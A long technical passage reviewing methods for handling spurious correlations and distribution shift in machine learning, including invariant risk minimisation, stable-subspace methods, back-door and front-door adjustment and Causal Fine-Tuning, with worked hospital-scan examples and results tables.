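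A third reply was that causal confusion produces shallow patterns, and that a larger model, which compresses its data better, will discard them in favour of the true causes. A test on video games gives this some support. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained models of 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters to copy human players, on up to about 7,000 hours of play. The models received both the images and the player's previous actions, so they could repeat the last action instead of using the images. To measure how much the models relied on the images, the researchers replaced some frames with frames from other scenes and recorded how much the predictions changed. Reliance on the images generally rose with the size of the model and of the dataset, except when there was very little data.

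A simple simulation of the brake-light problem gave much the same result. The simulated driver brakes exactly when there is an obstacle, and each obstacle lasts for several moments, so the brake light usually predicts braking too, but it is wrong whenever an obstacle appears or disappears. Networks with more layers learned to rely on the obstacle faster.

In both experiments, however, the true cause is in the input and some training examples contradict the misleading clue. But if nothing in the data indicates the weather, the correlation between shorts and ice cream is real information about the data, and the model that compresses the data best will include it. One commenter's version of the reply allows that a model could learn both the causes and the spurious correlations, since both reduce its error.

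Other commenters expected fine-tuning to solve the problem. One cited evidence that pretrained networks already contain the right features and need only a new final layer to use them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) is consistent with that. It began with questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly because of a spurious correlation, and produced a benchmark of 1,364 questions covering 124 kinds of correlation. The best of 15 vision-language models answered only 37.1% correctly, partly because the benchmark was built from one model's mistakes. Fine-tuning on artificial examples that emphasised spurious correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, and the improvement apparently extended to kinds of correlation that were not in those examples. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 37.1% doesn't show how well the best current models would do. The improvement matters more, because it suggests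 that the models could use the relevant evidence once their training data rewarded it.

Kirk and Krueger doubted that continued training on new data would be enough, since it might just teach the model the new data's spurious correlations. They accepted that training in the environment where the model will act would be better. An undated later post, *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, draws the same distinction and argues that developers need models that predict the consequences of their actions. Models also no longer learn only from fixed datasets. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own outputs, among the usual ways of adapting a pretrained model. It still finds that such models often do worse on data unlike their training data.

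The most discussed reply was that a model can learn about causation by reading. The pretraining corpus contains many explanations of what causes what, and people also learn most of their science from books. Models can improve at explicit causal problems. In *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026), language models answered questions about interventions more accurately the more generated examples they had trained on. Applying this skill to an unfamiliar system is harder. *CausalGame* (2026) placed language-model agents in games with a hidden mechanism, and even the agents that survived often did so by trial and error, without identifying the mechanism. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8%, and slightly lower, 65.4%, with the largest allowance for reasoning.

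Unlike those agents, a classifier trained on fixed data cannot act and observe the results. One commenter pointed out that even a model that understands causal inference may lack the data it needs, as it would if it had only the scanner mark.

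## Predicting only from stable relations, and the case against it

A developer whose training data come from several hospitals or regions can look for relations that hold in all of them and ignore the rest. Researchers call each such setting an environment. A predictor is invariant if it uses only features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. If h(X) stands for the features it uses, then

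P_s(Y | h(X)) is the same for every environment s.

The hope is that a relation unaffected by the differences between the training environments will also hold in the target.

Suppose the developer in the hospital example has equal amounts of data from two regions. In Region 1, as in the original source, the scanner mark appears on 90% of specialist scans and 10% of general ones. In Region 2 the figures are 70% and 30%. In both regions, half the scans come from specialist centres and half the patients have the disease. Among marked scans, 74% show disease in Region 1 and 62% in Region 2. Because the relation between the mark and disease differs between regions, an invariant predictor has to ignore the mark and give every patient a 50% chance of disease. This prediction is useless for diagnosis, but it is still correct in Case B, where the hospitals have swapped scanners and marked scans are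 less likely than unmarked ones to show disease.

### Training for stability

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss on the pooled data. In the example, the resulting model gives a marked scan a 68% chance of disease. Three alternatives keep the environments separate. Let R_s(f) be the average loss of model f in environment s.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which a single final classifier is the best possible one in every environment at once. This is hard to compute exactly, so developers usually minimise an approximation, which Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, write as

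Σ_s [ R_s(f) + λ ‖∇_w R_s(w·f)‖² ], evaluated at w = 1.

Here f gives each example a score, and w multiplies all the scores. If making the scores more or less confident would reduce the loss in some environment, the gradient there is not zero, which adds to the penalty. The developer chooses the penalty's weight, λ. In the example, a score corresponding to 68% is too cautious for Region 1 and too confident for Region 2, so both regions add to the penalty.

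A variance penalty, also known as risk extrapolation, minimises Σ_s R_s(f) + β Var(R_s(f)), which discourages differences in loss between environments. Worst-group training minimises the largest of the losses, max_s R_s(f). With the usual logarithmic loss, the four methods give these results:

| Method | What it minimises | Chance of disease for a marked scan |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Average loss | 68% |
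| Worst-group training | Loss in the worst environment | 62% |
| Variance penalty, with a very large β | Average loss plus differences in loss | 50% |
| IRM, solved exactly | Total loss, with one classifier that is best everywhere | 50% |

Worst-group training keeps using the mark because the mark is still useful in Region 2, the harder of the two regions, so it does almost as badly as ERM in Case B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a method for shifts between observed groups. It suits a target that resembles a mixture of those groups.

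None of the three alternatives can work without environment labels. Two identical regions, each with disease in 68% of marked scans, would produce the same pooled data as Regions 1 and 2. Splitting the pool at random does not help, because the parts would be alike, with no instability to detect.

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions by training a linear classifier on a frozen language model. In their confounding experiment, a hidden coin toss influenced the label and determined which artificial word they inserted into the text. The word did not match the coin toss in 1% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other and 100% in the target. IRM raised target accuracy from 50% to 64% on book reviews, from 24% to 70% on news and from 62% to 69% on film descriptions. It also beat ERM when the word's misleading correlation with the label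 came from the label itself or from selection. However, it lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points on data like the training set.

Other experiments used more natural shortcuts. In one, a classifier had to tell two professions apart from short biographies. The person's gender matched the one typical of the profession 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the link was reversed in the target. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% to 79%. In another experiment, actors' names inserted into film reviews predicted the sentiment. A strong penalty raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57% to 67%, but lowered it on unaltered reviews from 76% to 72%.

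These conditions favour IRM, because the researchers built the training environments to expose the shortcut and then reversed it. Results with naturally occurring environments are weaker. Tan and colleagues cite an earlier case study of language inference in which IRM improved little on ERM. Grunenwald and colleagues report that IRM did better in the same study once the environments were built to differ in a known bias.

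The confounding experiment also kept the coin fair everywhere and changed only its link to the text, as in Case B. In Case A, where specialist centres become rarer, the disease rate falls both among marked scans and overall, so neither relation is stable. If Case A were one of the training environments, no invariant predictor would exist, because even a constant prediction would be wrong in one of the two places.

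### "Causal" and "stable" are different properties

Stable features are the causes of the label in simple cases but not always, although people often treat the search for one as a search for the other. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) gives an example in which the label arises from one feature, and the regression on that feature alone has the same coefficients in every environment. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) constructs a case in which the stable features and the causes differ.

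Every variable in their example is 0 or 1. The label Y has ten recorded causes. It is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, except that a hidden variable U reverses it in 20% of cases. A recorded feature W is a noisy copy of U, so U confounds W and Y. The copy is wrong 1% of the time in the first source, 2% in the second and 50% in the target. Another feature, Z, is an effect of the label. It equals Y in 90% of cases and W in the rest, in all three environments. The causes also become more common from one environment to the next. Jalaldoust and colleagues compare three classifiers:

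| Classifier | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Uses only the ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Uses only Z, an effect of the label | 3% | 5% | 4% |

(The stated probabilities imply 1%, 2% and 50% for the first classifier and about 5% throughout for the third. The published figures may come from simulated samples.)

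The first classifier predicts the label from the causes and then uses W to correct the prediction. It is nearly perfect when W indicates U and no better than chance when it doesn't. The causal classifier is stable, but it is wrong whenever U reverses the label, because the ten causes contain no information about U. Z does contain that information, since it usually equals the final label. Using Z as the prediction can be wrong only in the 10% of cases where Z equals W, so the error cannot exceed 10% in any target where Z arises in the same way. Jalaldoust and colleagues use the example to introduce a general method for calculating such limits.

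Medical symptoms are natural candidates for features like Z. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. If the target population has a different range of skin tones, one symptom's relation to the disease may change. A model that uses the causes and the other symptom can still be invariant, and may be much more accurate than one that uses the causes alone.

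A true cause can also have an unstable relation to the label. In the earlier example, the treatment helped patients equally in both populations, but treated patients recovered more often where severe cases were rarer. A developer who selected features only because they were causes would have kept the treatment and made wrong predictions.

### The argument for learning each environment separately

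Reddy and colleagues think this kind of hidden confounding is common and explains why ERM often does as well as methods designed for invariance. They study environments that differ in P(U) and argue that a good predictor must learn relations specific to each environment.

With I(A; B) for the information that A gives about B, Ŷ for the prediction and S for the environment, they begin with the equation

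I(Y; Ŷ) = I(h(X); Y | S) − I(h(X); Y | Ŷ) + ½[I(Y; S) − I(Y; S | h(X))] + ½[I(h(X); S) − I(h(X); S | Y)].

The left side is the information the prediction gives about the label. On the right, the first term is the information the features give about the label within environments, which Reddy and colleagues call conditional informativeness. The second is the part of the features' information that the prediction doesn't use. The brackets compare how much labels vary between environments before and after accounting for features, and how much features vary before and after accounting for labels. IRM and similar methods try to reduce some of the bracketed quantities.

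Reddy and colleagues then claim that the bracketed terms cancel when U confounds X and Y and one of the two causes the other. That would leave only the first two terms, so the best strategy would be to learn as much as possible within each environment and use all of it.

The equation is correct, but the cancellation does not hold in general. The proof requires one bracket to be at least zero and the other to be at most zero, but the two are always equal, so this is possible only if both are zero. The treatment example is a counterexample. When the data come equally from the source and the target with fewer severe cases, treatment gives about 0.011 bits of information about recovery. Within the two populations, it gives 0.008 bits on average. The brackets account for the difference, so they are not zero.

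The simulation by Reddy and colleagues is better evidence. Y depends on X and U, and the average value of U differs between environments. Y rises with X within each environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. They saw similar behaviour from IRM, the variance penalty and worst-group training. The regression recovered the correct sign when they added summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean.

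In a simpler version with invented numbers, Y = X − 2U, where X is U plus some noise and U is 0, 5 and 10 in three environments. Within an environment, raising X by 1 raises Y by 1. Across environments, the average of X rises from 0 to 5 to 10 while the average of Y falls from 0 to −5 to −10, so the pooled regression has a slope of about −1. But the average of X in an environment, m, gives the value of U, so the rule Y = X − 2m is right in all three. It also works in a fourth environment with a new value of U, if the developer has enough unlabelled inputs from there to estimate m.

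The rule is itself invariant, because Y has the same relation to X and m in every environment. Learning about the environment and looking for stable relations are therefore less opposed than Reddy and colleagues suggest. Looking for stable relations fails when it is restricted to the features of a single example. Their remedy also requires that m change only because U does. If a new instrument added 5 to every measurement of X, the rule would correct for this as if U had changed and make every prediction 5 too low.

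### Results on real tables

Reddy and colleagues also compared the methods on the tabular datasets they had checked for signs of hidden confounding. With randomly chosen training settings, average accuracy in new environments was 77% for XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, and 73% for an ordinary neural network. Worst-group training reached 72%, IRM 65% and the variance penalty 63%. When they tuned the settings and repeated the test on five datasets, the neural network reached 81%, worst-group training 80% and IRM 65%.

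IRM's low scores probably result more from failed training than from accuracy lost by requiring invariance. On three of the five tuned datasets, its accuracy was identical to two decimal places across five random starts, as one would expect if it always predicted the more common label. On the diabetes data it averaged 43%, with a standard deviation of 32 points.

Reddy and colleagues also found that conditional informativeness, minus the unused information, rose with accuracy across methods. This is weak evidence for their theory, because more accurate models usually have more informative features whether or not there is a confounder.

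*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) is the broadest comparison of causal and non-causal features. It covers 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several environments. Nastl and Hardt used published research and expert advice to sort the features by their likely causal relation to the target. For diabetes, they classed education and former smoking as causal. They classed obesity as "arguably causal", because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain, and high blood pressure as "anti-causal", meaning a likely effect of the disease. They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features, about 42,000 models in all.

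In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the training environments and new ones. Their accuracy usually fell no more in a new environment than that of models with only causal features, and in seven tasks it fell significantly less. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments. IRM, risk extrapolation and similar methods needed at least two training environments, so Nastl and Hardt could apply them to only eight tasks. In those tasks, none of these methods beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

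This is partly because the causal sets were very small. The hospital mortality task had 7,491 features, of which Nastl and Hardt classified five as causal. In seven tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the most common label. The classification is also uncertain, and a recorded cause may share an unrecorded cause with the label. The study therefore shows that discarding everything except the known causes is a poor strategy for data like these, but not how well a complete set of causes would do.

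A smaller result also supports using more than the stable relations. In *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025), a model trained on patients aged up to 75 was tested on older ones. The paper reports that a version with all the variables did even better than the version with only direct causes, possibly because the other variables contained information that the recorded causes missed.

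Nastl and Hardt suggest a theoretical reason for their findings. They say that the best classifier in one environment is also the best in the others if each environment is a reweighting of the others and no combination of features and label is given zero weight. This claim needs a further condition, such as weights that depend only on the features. For example, Case B is a reweighting of the original source, since both include marked and unmarked scans with and without disease, but the best rule is reversed.

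### What the guarantee covers

Defenders of causal prediction can reply that its guarantee is for the worst case, not for the average benchmark. Nastl and Hardt accept that the causal predictor has the smallest possible worst-case error over all targets in which someone has altered the features, however drastically. But a predictor that is safe against every alteration may do worse than others when the alteration is mild, and in their simulations causal features came out ahead only when the shift was strong.

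In the three-classifier example, the error of the first, unstable classifier equals the share of cases in which W is a wrong copy of U. This share is at most 2% in the sources, and it would have to exceed 20% in the target before the causal classifier did better. On a benchmark where it rose to 10%, the unstable classifier would still do better by a wide margin, although the causal classifier's guarantee would still hold.

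The guarantee also requires that the data include every direct cause of the label and that the process producing the label stay the same. Hidden confounding can break these conditions, since an unobserved confounder is itself a missing cause. In Jalaldoust and colleagues' example, the causal classifier is stable anyway because U is unrelated to the ten causes and equally common everywhere. If U reversed the label in 40% of target cases, the classifier's error there would be 40%.

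Kostin and colleagues accept that ERM frequently beats invariant methods on realistic benchmarks. They explain that the available environments often vary too little to reveal which features are invariant, and that the invariant features may predict poorly on the target of interest. Because source data alone cannot show which predictor will work best on the target, they suggest using a few labelled target examples to choose among several candidates.

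For linear regression, finding the best candidate provably requires a number of labelled examples roughly proportional to log(M)/Δ, where M is the number of candidates and Δ is the gap in target error between the best candidate and the others. With substantially fewer examples, no algorithm can reliably find the best one. Large shifts tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful where direct transfer is most dangerous. When the gap is small, choosing the wrong candidate adds little error.

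### Looking for a stable subspace

Some methods try to find stable relations while allowing for an unobserved confounder, but they need strong assumptions. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) mentions two, including NegDRO, that require a linear model of the whole system and additive shifts.

Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, need only one labelled source and some unlabelled inputs from the target. Their model, with the letters changed to match those used so far, is

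Y = β·X + γ·U + noise
X = ΘZ + ΔU + noise.

U is the hidden confounder, whose distribution changes. Z is another hidden variable, whose distribution stays the same and which affects the label only through X. The matrices Θ and Δ determine which directions of the input each of them influences. If these directions do not overlap, a rule restricted to the directions of Z has the same best coefficients in source and target. The developer cannot observe either variable, but a change in the spread of U changes the spread of the inputs only along its own directions. The method therefore looks for a small set of directions, V, that predict the label well and along which the inputs vary equally in both datasets. It minimises

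source error + υ‖α‖² + (η/2)‖Vᵀ(Σ* − Σ)V‖²,

where α contains the coefficients of the rule, and Σ and Σ* measure the variances and covariances of the inputs in source and target. A larger η puts more weight on stability and less on accuracy in the source.

Dropping the unstable directions does not always help. Suppose one feature equals U plus noise of variance 1, and the variance of U rises from 1 in the source to 4 in the target. If the feature has no direct effect on the label and γ is 1, its best coefficient is 0.5 in the source and 0.8 in the target. Dropping the feature sets its coefficient to 0, which is further from 0.8 than 0.5 is, so direct transfer does better. If the feature also has a direct effect of −0.75, the best coefficients are −0.25 and 0.05, and dropping it is much better. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues derive a general condition for when dropping is better, but checking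 it requires knowing β and γ, which cannot be determined from the source data.

The method also assumes that U influences the inputs in the same way everywhere. In Case B, half the scans in both the source and the target have the mark, so its variance is unchanged. The method would classify the mark as stable and keep it.

Dharmakeerthi and colleagues tried the method on four real datasets. In one, they predicted the economic output of European regions, training on historically rural regions and testing on urban ones. They chose the settings using labels for about 20% of the target data, and greater stability improved the predictions. The other three datasets covered forest fires in different seasons, bicycle rentals in spring and autumn, and the quality of white and red wine. For all three, they chose the settings by rules of thumb that need no target labels, and target error was lower than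 with direct transfer. Every setting they tried improved on direct transfer with the wine data, but some did not with the fire and bicycle data.

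## Estimating the effect of an intervention on the input

One way to stop a model relying on a hidden variable is to drop unstable features. Another is to keep the whole input and estimate P(Y|do(x)) instead of P(Y|X). The intervention removes the arrow from the hidden variable U to the input, so the strength of that arrow in the source or the target doesn't affect P(Y|do(x)).

The two quantities differ only in how they weight the values of U:

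P(y|x) = Σᵤ P(y|x,u) P(u|x)

P(y|do(x)) = Σᵤ P(y|x,u) P(u)

P(y|x) and P(y|do(x)) both average P(y|x,u) over the values of U, but P(y|x) weights each value by its frequency among examples with input x, while P(y|do(x)) weights it by its overall frequency. If P(y|x,u) and P(u) are the same in source and target, then P(y|do(x)) is also the same, however much the link between U and X changes. Mao and colleagues prove this for their diagram of image recognition and propose predicting with P(Y|do(x)) in place of the unknown P*(Y|X).

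In the hospital example, the scanner mark has no effect on the disease, so P(disease|do(mark)) is the overall disease rate, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The table compares the learned rule, which gives marked scans a 74% chance of disease and unmarked scans 26%, with the interventional rule, which gives every scan 50%. Squared error is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease.

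| | Source | Case A (fewer specialist centres) | Case B (scanners swapped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease among marked scans | 74% | 50% | 26% |
| Disease among unmarked scans | 26% | 21% | 74% |
| Disease rate under do(mark) | 50% | 26% | 50% |
| Squared error of the learned rule | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Squared error of always predicting 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In Case B, the interventional rule is much better than the learned one, although it is still wrong for both kinds of scan. P(Y|do(x)) is stable there but differs from P*(Y|X).

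In Case A, the interventional rule does worse because specialist centres have become rarer, which lowers P(Y|do(x)) from 50% to 26%. Even a developer who knew the new value would only match the learned rule's error of 0.19.

When nothing changes from the source, the interventional rule raises the error from 0.19 to 0.25, because it ignores the mark, which is evidence about the disease there.

Yu and colleagues explicitly assume that P(U) stays the same. They defend P(Y|do(x)), which assumes no relation between U and X, as a neutral default because the developer does not know how the two will be related in the target. This is reasonable if the relation could change in either direction, but it ignores useful information if the relation will probably stay much the same.

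### When the trade is worthwhile

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, work out when the cautious prediction is also the best one. They consider numerical labels of the form

Y = f(X) + e,

where f is the effect of the input and e is an error term that averages zero and depends partly on U. If someone predicts with f, the expected squared error is the variance of e in every target where U is distributed as before. Now consider a target in which U has no influence on the input. There, e is unrelated to X, so no function of X can have a smaller error than f. If this target is possible, f therefore has the smallest worst-case error, however unlikely that target may be.

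In the hospital example, the equivalent target is a setting where hospitals receive their scanners at random. The learned rule's squared error there would be 0.31, higher than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

A developer who can rule out such a target may be able to improve on f. Christiansen and colleagues prove that any function with a smaller worst-case error than f can differ from f by only a limited amount, which depends on the variance of e. But the developer must know which targets are possible, because if the actual target is outside the expected range, the new function can do worse than f.

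The developer can also reduce this drawback by intervening on only part of the input. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) describes a hypothetical model that diagnoses lung cancer from whether a patient has chest pain and whether they take aspirin. Smoking, which is not recorded, causes both lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart disease. Aspirin use is therefore a sign of smoking, but its reliability depends on each hospital's prescribing habits. Aspirin also relieves chest pain, and this effect is the same at every hospital.

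Intervening on aspirin alone gives

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

Under this rule, taking aspirin is no longer evidence of smoking, but the absence of pain is still weaker evidence against cancer in a patient who takes aspirin, because aspirin relieves pain. We can estimate both factors on the right from the source data. However, P(cancer) stays the same in the target only if smoking is equally common there, an assumption that fails in Case A.

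Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated this situation with different prescribing habits. Ordinary regression had a smaller error than the interventional rule when the habits were close to those in the training data. As the habits moved further from the training data, the regression's error grew quickly, while the interventional rule's error stayed roughly constant.

Their results on real data were mixed. They predicted hourly bicycle rentals in one season from the other three seasons of the same year. The interventional rule beat ordinary regression in four of eight tests. Its worst result, an error of 54.8 against 47.7 for ordinary regression, came in the season where ordinary regression also did worst. Nobody knows the true causal diagram for bicycle rentals, so the one they assumed may have been wrong.

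### Why inputs and labels are not enough

P(Y|do(x)) is not identifiable from X and Y alone. Suppose a different set of hospitals has no hidden variable. Half the scans have a bright patch, and the label depends directly on the patch, with radiologists recording disease in 74% of scans that have it and 26% of scans that don't. The data look exactly like the source data in the original example, but setting the patch on every scan would now produce a disease label in 74% of them, instead of the original 50%. Collecting more data of the same kind would not make it possible to distinguish the two situations.

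If someone put the mark on every scan, the half that already had it would still show disease 74% of the time. We can't tell from the data how often the other half would show disease, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 37% to 87%.

A record of U would solve the problem by letting the developer calculate the second sum at the start of this section directly. This method is called back-door adjustment. The first attempts to use it with pretrained models lacked a record of U and used stand-ins for it.

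*DeVLBert* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea during pretraining. The model learned from about three million captioned web images by predicting hidden words and objects. In this collection, an image whose caption includes the word "instrument" has a 5.98% chance of containing a shirt, probably because people play instruments and wear shirts. Zhang and colleagues reduced this figure to 3.10% by adjusting for 156 common nouns and 1,600 classes of object as possible confounders.

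The adjusted model was also better at finding the image that matches a caption. Without training on that task, it ranked the right image first 36.0% of the time, compared with 31.9% for the unadjusted model. But another version of the same adjustment lowered the figure to 25.4%, so the implementation mattered at least as much as the formula. The method also cannot adjust for the influence of a photographer or website if no noun or object indicates it. Zhang and colleagues say they were not aiming for causal inference in the strict sense.

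In *Interventional Few-Shot Learning*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treated pretrained knowledge as the confounder in tasks with only one or a few labelled images per class. A stronger pretrained network raised average accuracy but lowered it on test images unlike the training examples. In one case, most of the dogs in the training images stood on yellow grass, and the model classified lions on yellow grass as dogs. The network already recognised grass well, so grass was an easy feature to use.

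One of their remedies divides the features into groups, makes a prediction from each group, and averages the predictions. This remedy and two related ones improved every few-shot method tested, but it is doubtful that they removed a confounder. The pretrained network is the same for every example in the task, so it cannot create a correlation between examples. The correlation between dogs and yellow grass came from the small training set, though pretraining helps explain why the model relied on it.

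### Front-door adjustment

In *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer*, Yang, Huang and Wei also treat the pretraining data as a confounder, but they point out that back-door adjustment would require access to those data, which developers seldom have. They instead use front-door adjustment, which works without a record of U but requires a recorded mediator M, a variable through which the input has its whole effect on the label.

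Suppose a treatment consists of iron tablets, which help patients only by raising the level of iron in their blood. Severity of illness is unrecorded, and it affects who gets the tablets and who recovers, but it affects iron levels only through the tablets. The analyst first measures how the tablets change iron levels. Severity does not distort this comparison. The analyst then compares patients with different iron levels among those who took the tablets, and separately among those who did not. Severity does not distort these comparisons either, because within each group it is unrelated to iron. Chaining the two steps gives

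P(y|do(x)) = Σₘ P(m|x) Σₓ′ P(y|x′,m) P(x′),

where x′ runs over all values of the input, whichever one the patient actually had.

*Revisiting Few-Shot Learning from a Causal Perspective* (Lin and Lai, 2022) applies the formula to pretrained models, with an image's representation as the mediator. In the iron example, the data contain every combination of x′ and m, because some patients who take the tablets still have low iron and some who do not take them have high iron. But an encoder normally gives each image exactly one representation, so no image occurs with the representation of a different image. The data therefore contain nothing from which to estimate P(y|x′,m) for such pairs, and the model has to extrapolate.

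Lin and Lai also show that several earlier few-shot methods fit the formula, including one that classifies an image by its similarity to each training example. They take this to explain why those methods work, but it may equally mean that the formula is loose enough to describe almost any method that compares a new example with old ones.

Because averaging predictions over many values of x′ and m is slow, many methods also approximate this step by averaging the features first and making a single prediction from the result. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves some confounding in place and add a penalty to reduce it. Their method improved on earlier fine-tuning methods by up to 4.76%.

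*Bridge* (Hong, Liu et al., 2026) uses the same approximation to detect objects with frozen image models, including DINOv3 and Stable Diffusion. In one of its examples, a detector trained on about 3,000 street scenes mistook a bicycle near a person for a rider. The method beat the best earlier one by 0.4 to 3.8 points of average precision on all five of the paper's benchmarks, which include changes of camera, weather and artistic style. But the average over x′ in the formula should be the same for every image, and the paper's module estimates it from the image being processed. The module is therefore closer to a learned filter that removes redundant features. The improvement is useful either way, but it is weak evidence that front-door adjustment caused it.

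### Splitting an image into two parts

Mao and colleagues handle mismatched pairs more directly. They assume that an image x consists of spurious factors w, such as patches of blue water or the texture of feathers, and causal factors z, such as the shape of a waterbird. The person who labels the image looks only at z. The hidden variable can affect w and the label, but it affects z only through w. Under these assumptions,

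P(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(z,w)) = P(y|do(z)) = Σ_w′ P(y|z,w′) P(w′).

The first step splits the image into its two parts. The second drops w, because w affects the label only through z. The third applies back-door adjustment, using the spurious factors of other images in place of the unrecorded U.

Nobody has labelled z and w, so Mao and colleagues use two inputs to a neural network as approximations. One is the representation r from a pretrained encoder, which they assume contains all of z. The other is a jumbled set of patches from an image x′, which passes through a small network. Jumbling destroys the overall shape of the object but keeps colour, texture and background. The procedure is then as follows:

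1. In training, pair the representation of each image with patches from a random image of the same class, and train the network to predict that class.
2. To classify a new image, pair its representation with patches from 256 random training images of any class.
3. Average the predictions.

In training, the network can easily get information about the background from the patches, so it gains less from extracting the same information from r. When the network classifies a new image, the patches are random, and their influence largely averages out. This separation is not guaranteed, because the network can still learn to use a misleading clue in r if that clue is hard to read from the patches. The network also has to extrapolate when the shape of a waterbird is combined with patches from a landbird, because the training pairs always come from the same class.

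The method did well on two artificial datasets. In the first, the colour of the background matched the handwritten digit in training but not in testing. Ordinary training was 99.5% accurate on data like the training set and 8.3% accurate when the colours no longer matched. The method scored 82.9% and 51.4% respectively. The second dataset placed waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 52.0% to 77.9%, slightly above the 76.9% of worst-group training, which needs labels for the backgrounds.

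Much of this improvement did not depend on the averaging. The same networks reached 38.8% on the digits and 71.6% on the birds with a single forward pass instead of the average.

On more natural shifts, the gains depended on the encoder. With SimCLR, an encoder pretrained without labels, accuracy on ImageNet Sketch rose from 27.4% to 29.5%. With the standard ResNet-50, which was trained with labels, it rose from 14.5% to 22.6%, but a rival method that uses no causal diagram reached 22.5%. On artistic renditions, the rival did better with two of the three encoders trained with labels. Mao and colleagues suggest that these encoders may have lost some of the causal information, which would violate their assumption about r. For the sketches and renditions, they reported the best accuracy on the same images they used to select the model, so these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

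### Causal Fine-Tuning, step by step

Yu and colleagues adapted the approach for fine-tuning language models, in a method called Causal Fine-Tuning. It needs only one labelled dataset and no record of where each example came from. Its main new idea is to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Both versions can represent what a review means, but the fine-tuned version has also learned the peculiarities of the labelled data. The features they share should therefore be more stable.

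The method has four parts, which train together:

1. **Two views.** Make two copies of BERT. Freeze one and fine-tune the other on the labelled reviews. Each review then has two representations, r₀ from the frozen copy and r₁ from the tuned copy.
2. **A stable part.** Train a small network to turn either representation into a shorter list of numbers, C, by minimising

   ‖p(c|r₀) − p(c|r₁)‖² − H(p(c|r₀)) − H(p(c|r₁)).

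The first term makes the two versions of C agree. H is entropy, a measure of spread, and the last two terms prevent the network from achieving agreement by giving every review the same C.
3. **Low-level features.** The model divides the review into ten stretches of text and averages BERT's initial word representations within each. It then averages the ten results and passes them through another small network. The output is Φ, which is meant to capture superficial clues such as tags.
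4. **Adjustment.** The model predicts the label from the review's C and the Φ of other reviews in the same batch. For a new review, it does this 20 times and averages the predictions.

The developer can discard the frozen copy after training, so the final model is about the same size as an ordinary fine-tuned one.

The fourth step approximates

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_Φ′ P(y|Φ′,C) P(Φ′),

which has the same form as Mao and colleagues' last sum. It is valid if C is the only direct cause of the label, if the hidden variable that affects the label reaches the text only through Φ, and if the change between source and target affects only features that appear in r₁ and not in r₀.

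The published training algorithm differs from this formula in one respect: it shuffles Φ among the reviews while the classifier is learning. The formula requires a classifier that has first learned how the label depends on C and Φ together, and only then averages over Φ. Shuffled features contain no information about a review's label, so the best classifier would ignore them and predict from C alone. In Mao and colleagues' method, by contrast, the patches come from the same class during training, so they are informative.

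### What the experiments found

Yu and colleagues used 5,000 reviews per class for training, holding back a fifth of them to choose the best version of each model, and tested on 2,000 per class. They added the website tags by attaching strings such as "amazon.xxx" to the words "the" and "and". The tags matched the label 90% of the time in training, and the table gives average F1 scores over five runs as this share falls in the test data. Weight averaging is a general-purpose technique that averages a model's weights from several points in training.

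| Tags that match the label in the test data | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.39 | 78.05 | 64.75 | 51.36 | 37.78 |
| Weight averaging | 91.26 | 80.34 | 69.63 | 58.59 | 47.41 |
| Causal Fine-Tuning | 90.59 | 80.32 | 70.08 | 59.68 | 49.22 |
| Same, using only C | 91.07 | 78.93 | 66.80 | 54.62 | 42.25 |
| Same, with Φ not shuffled | 89.98 | 71.31 | 52.66 | 33.96 | 15.05 |
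| Same, with two identical views | 91.24 | 77.85 | 64.44 | 50.92 | 37.24 |

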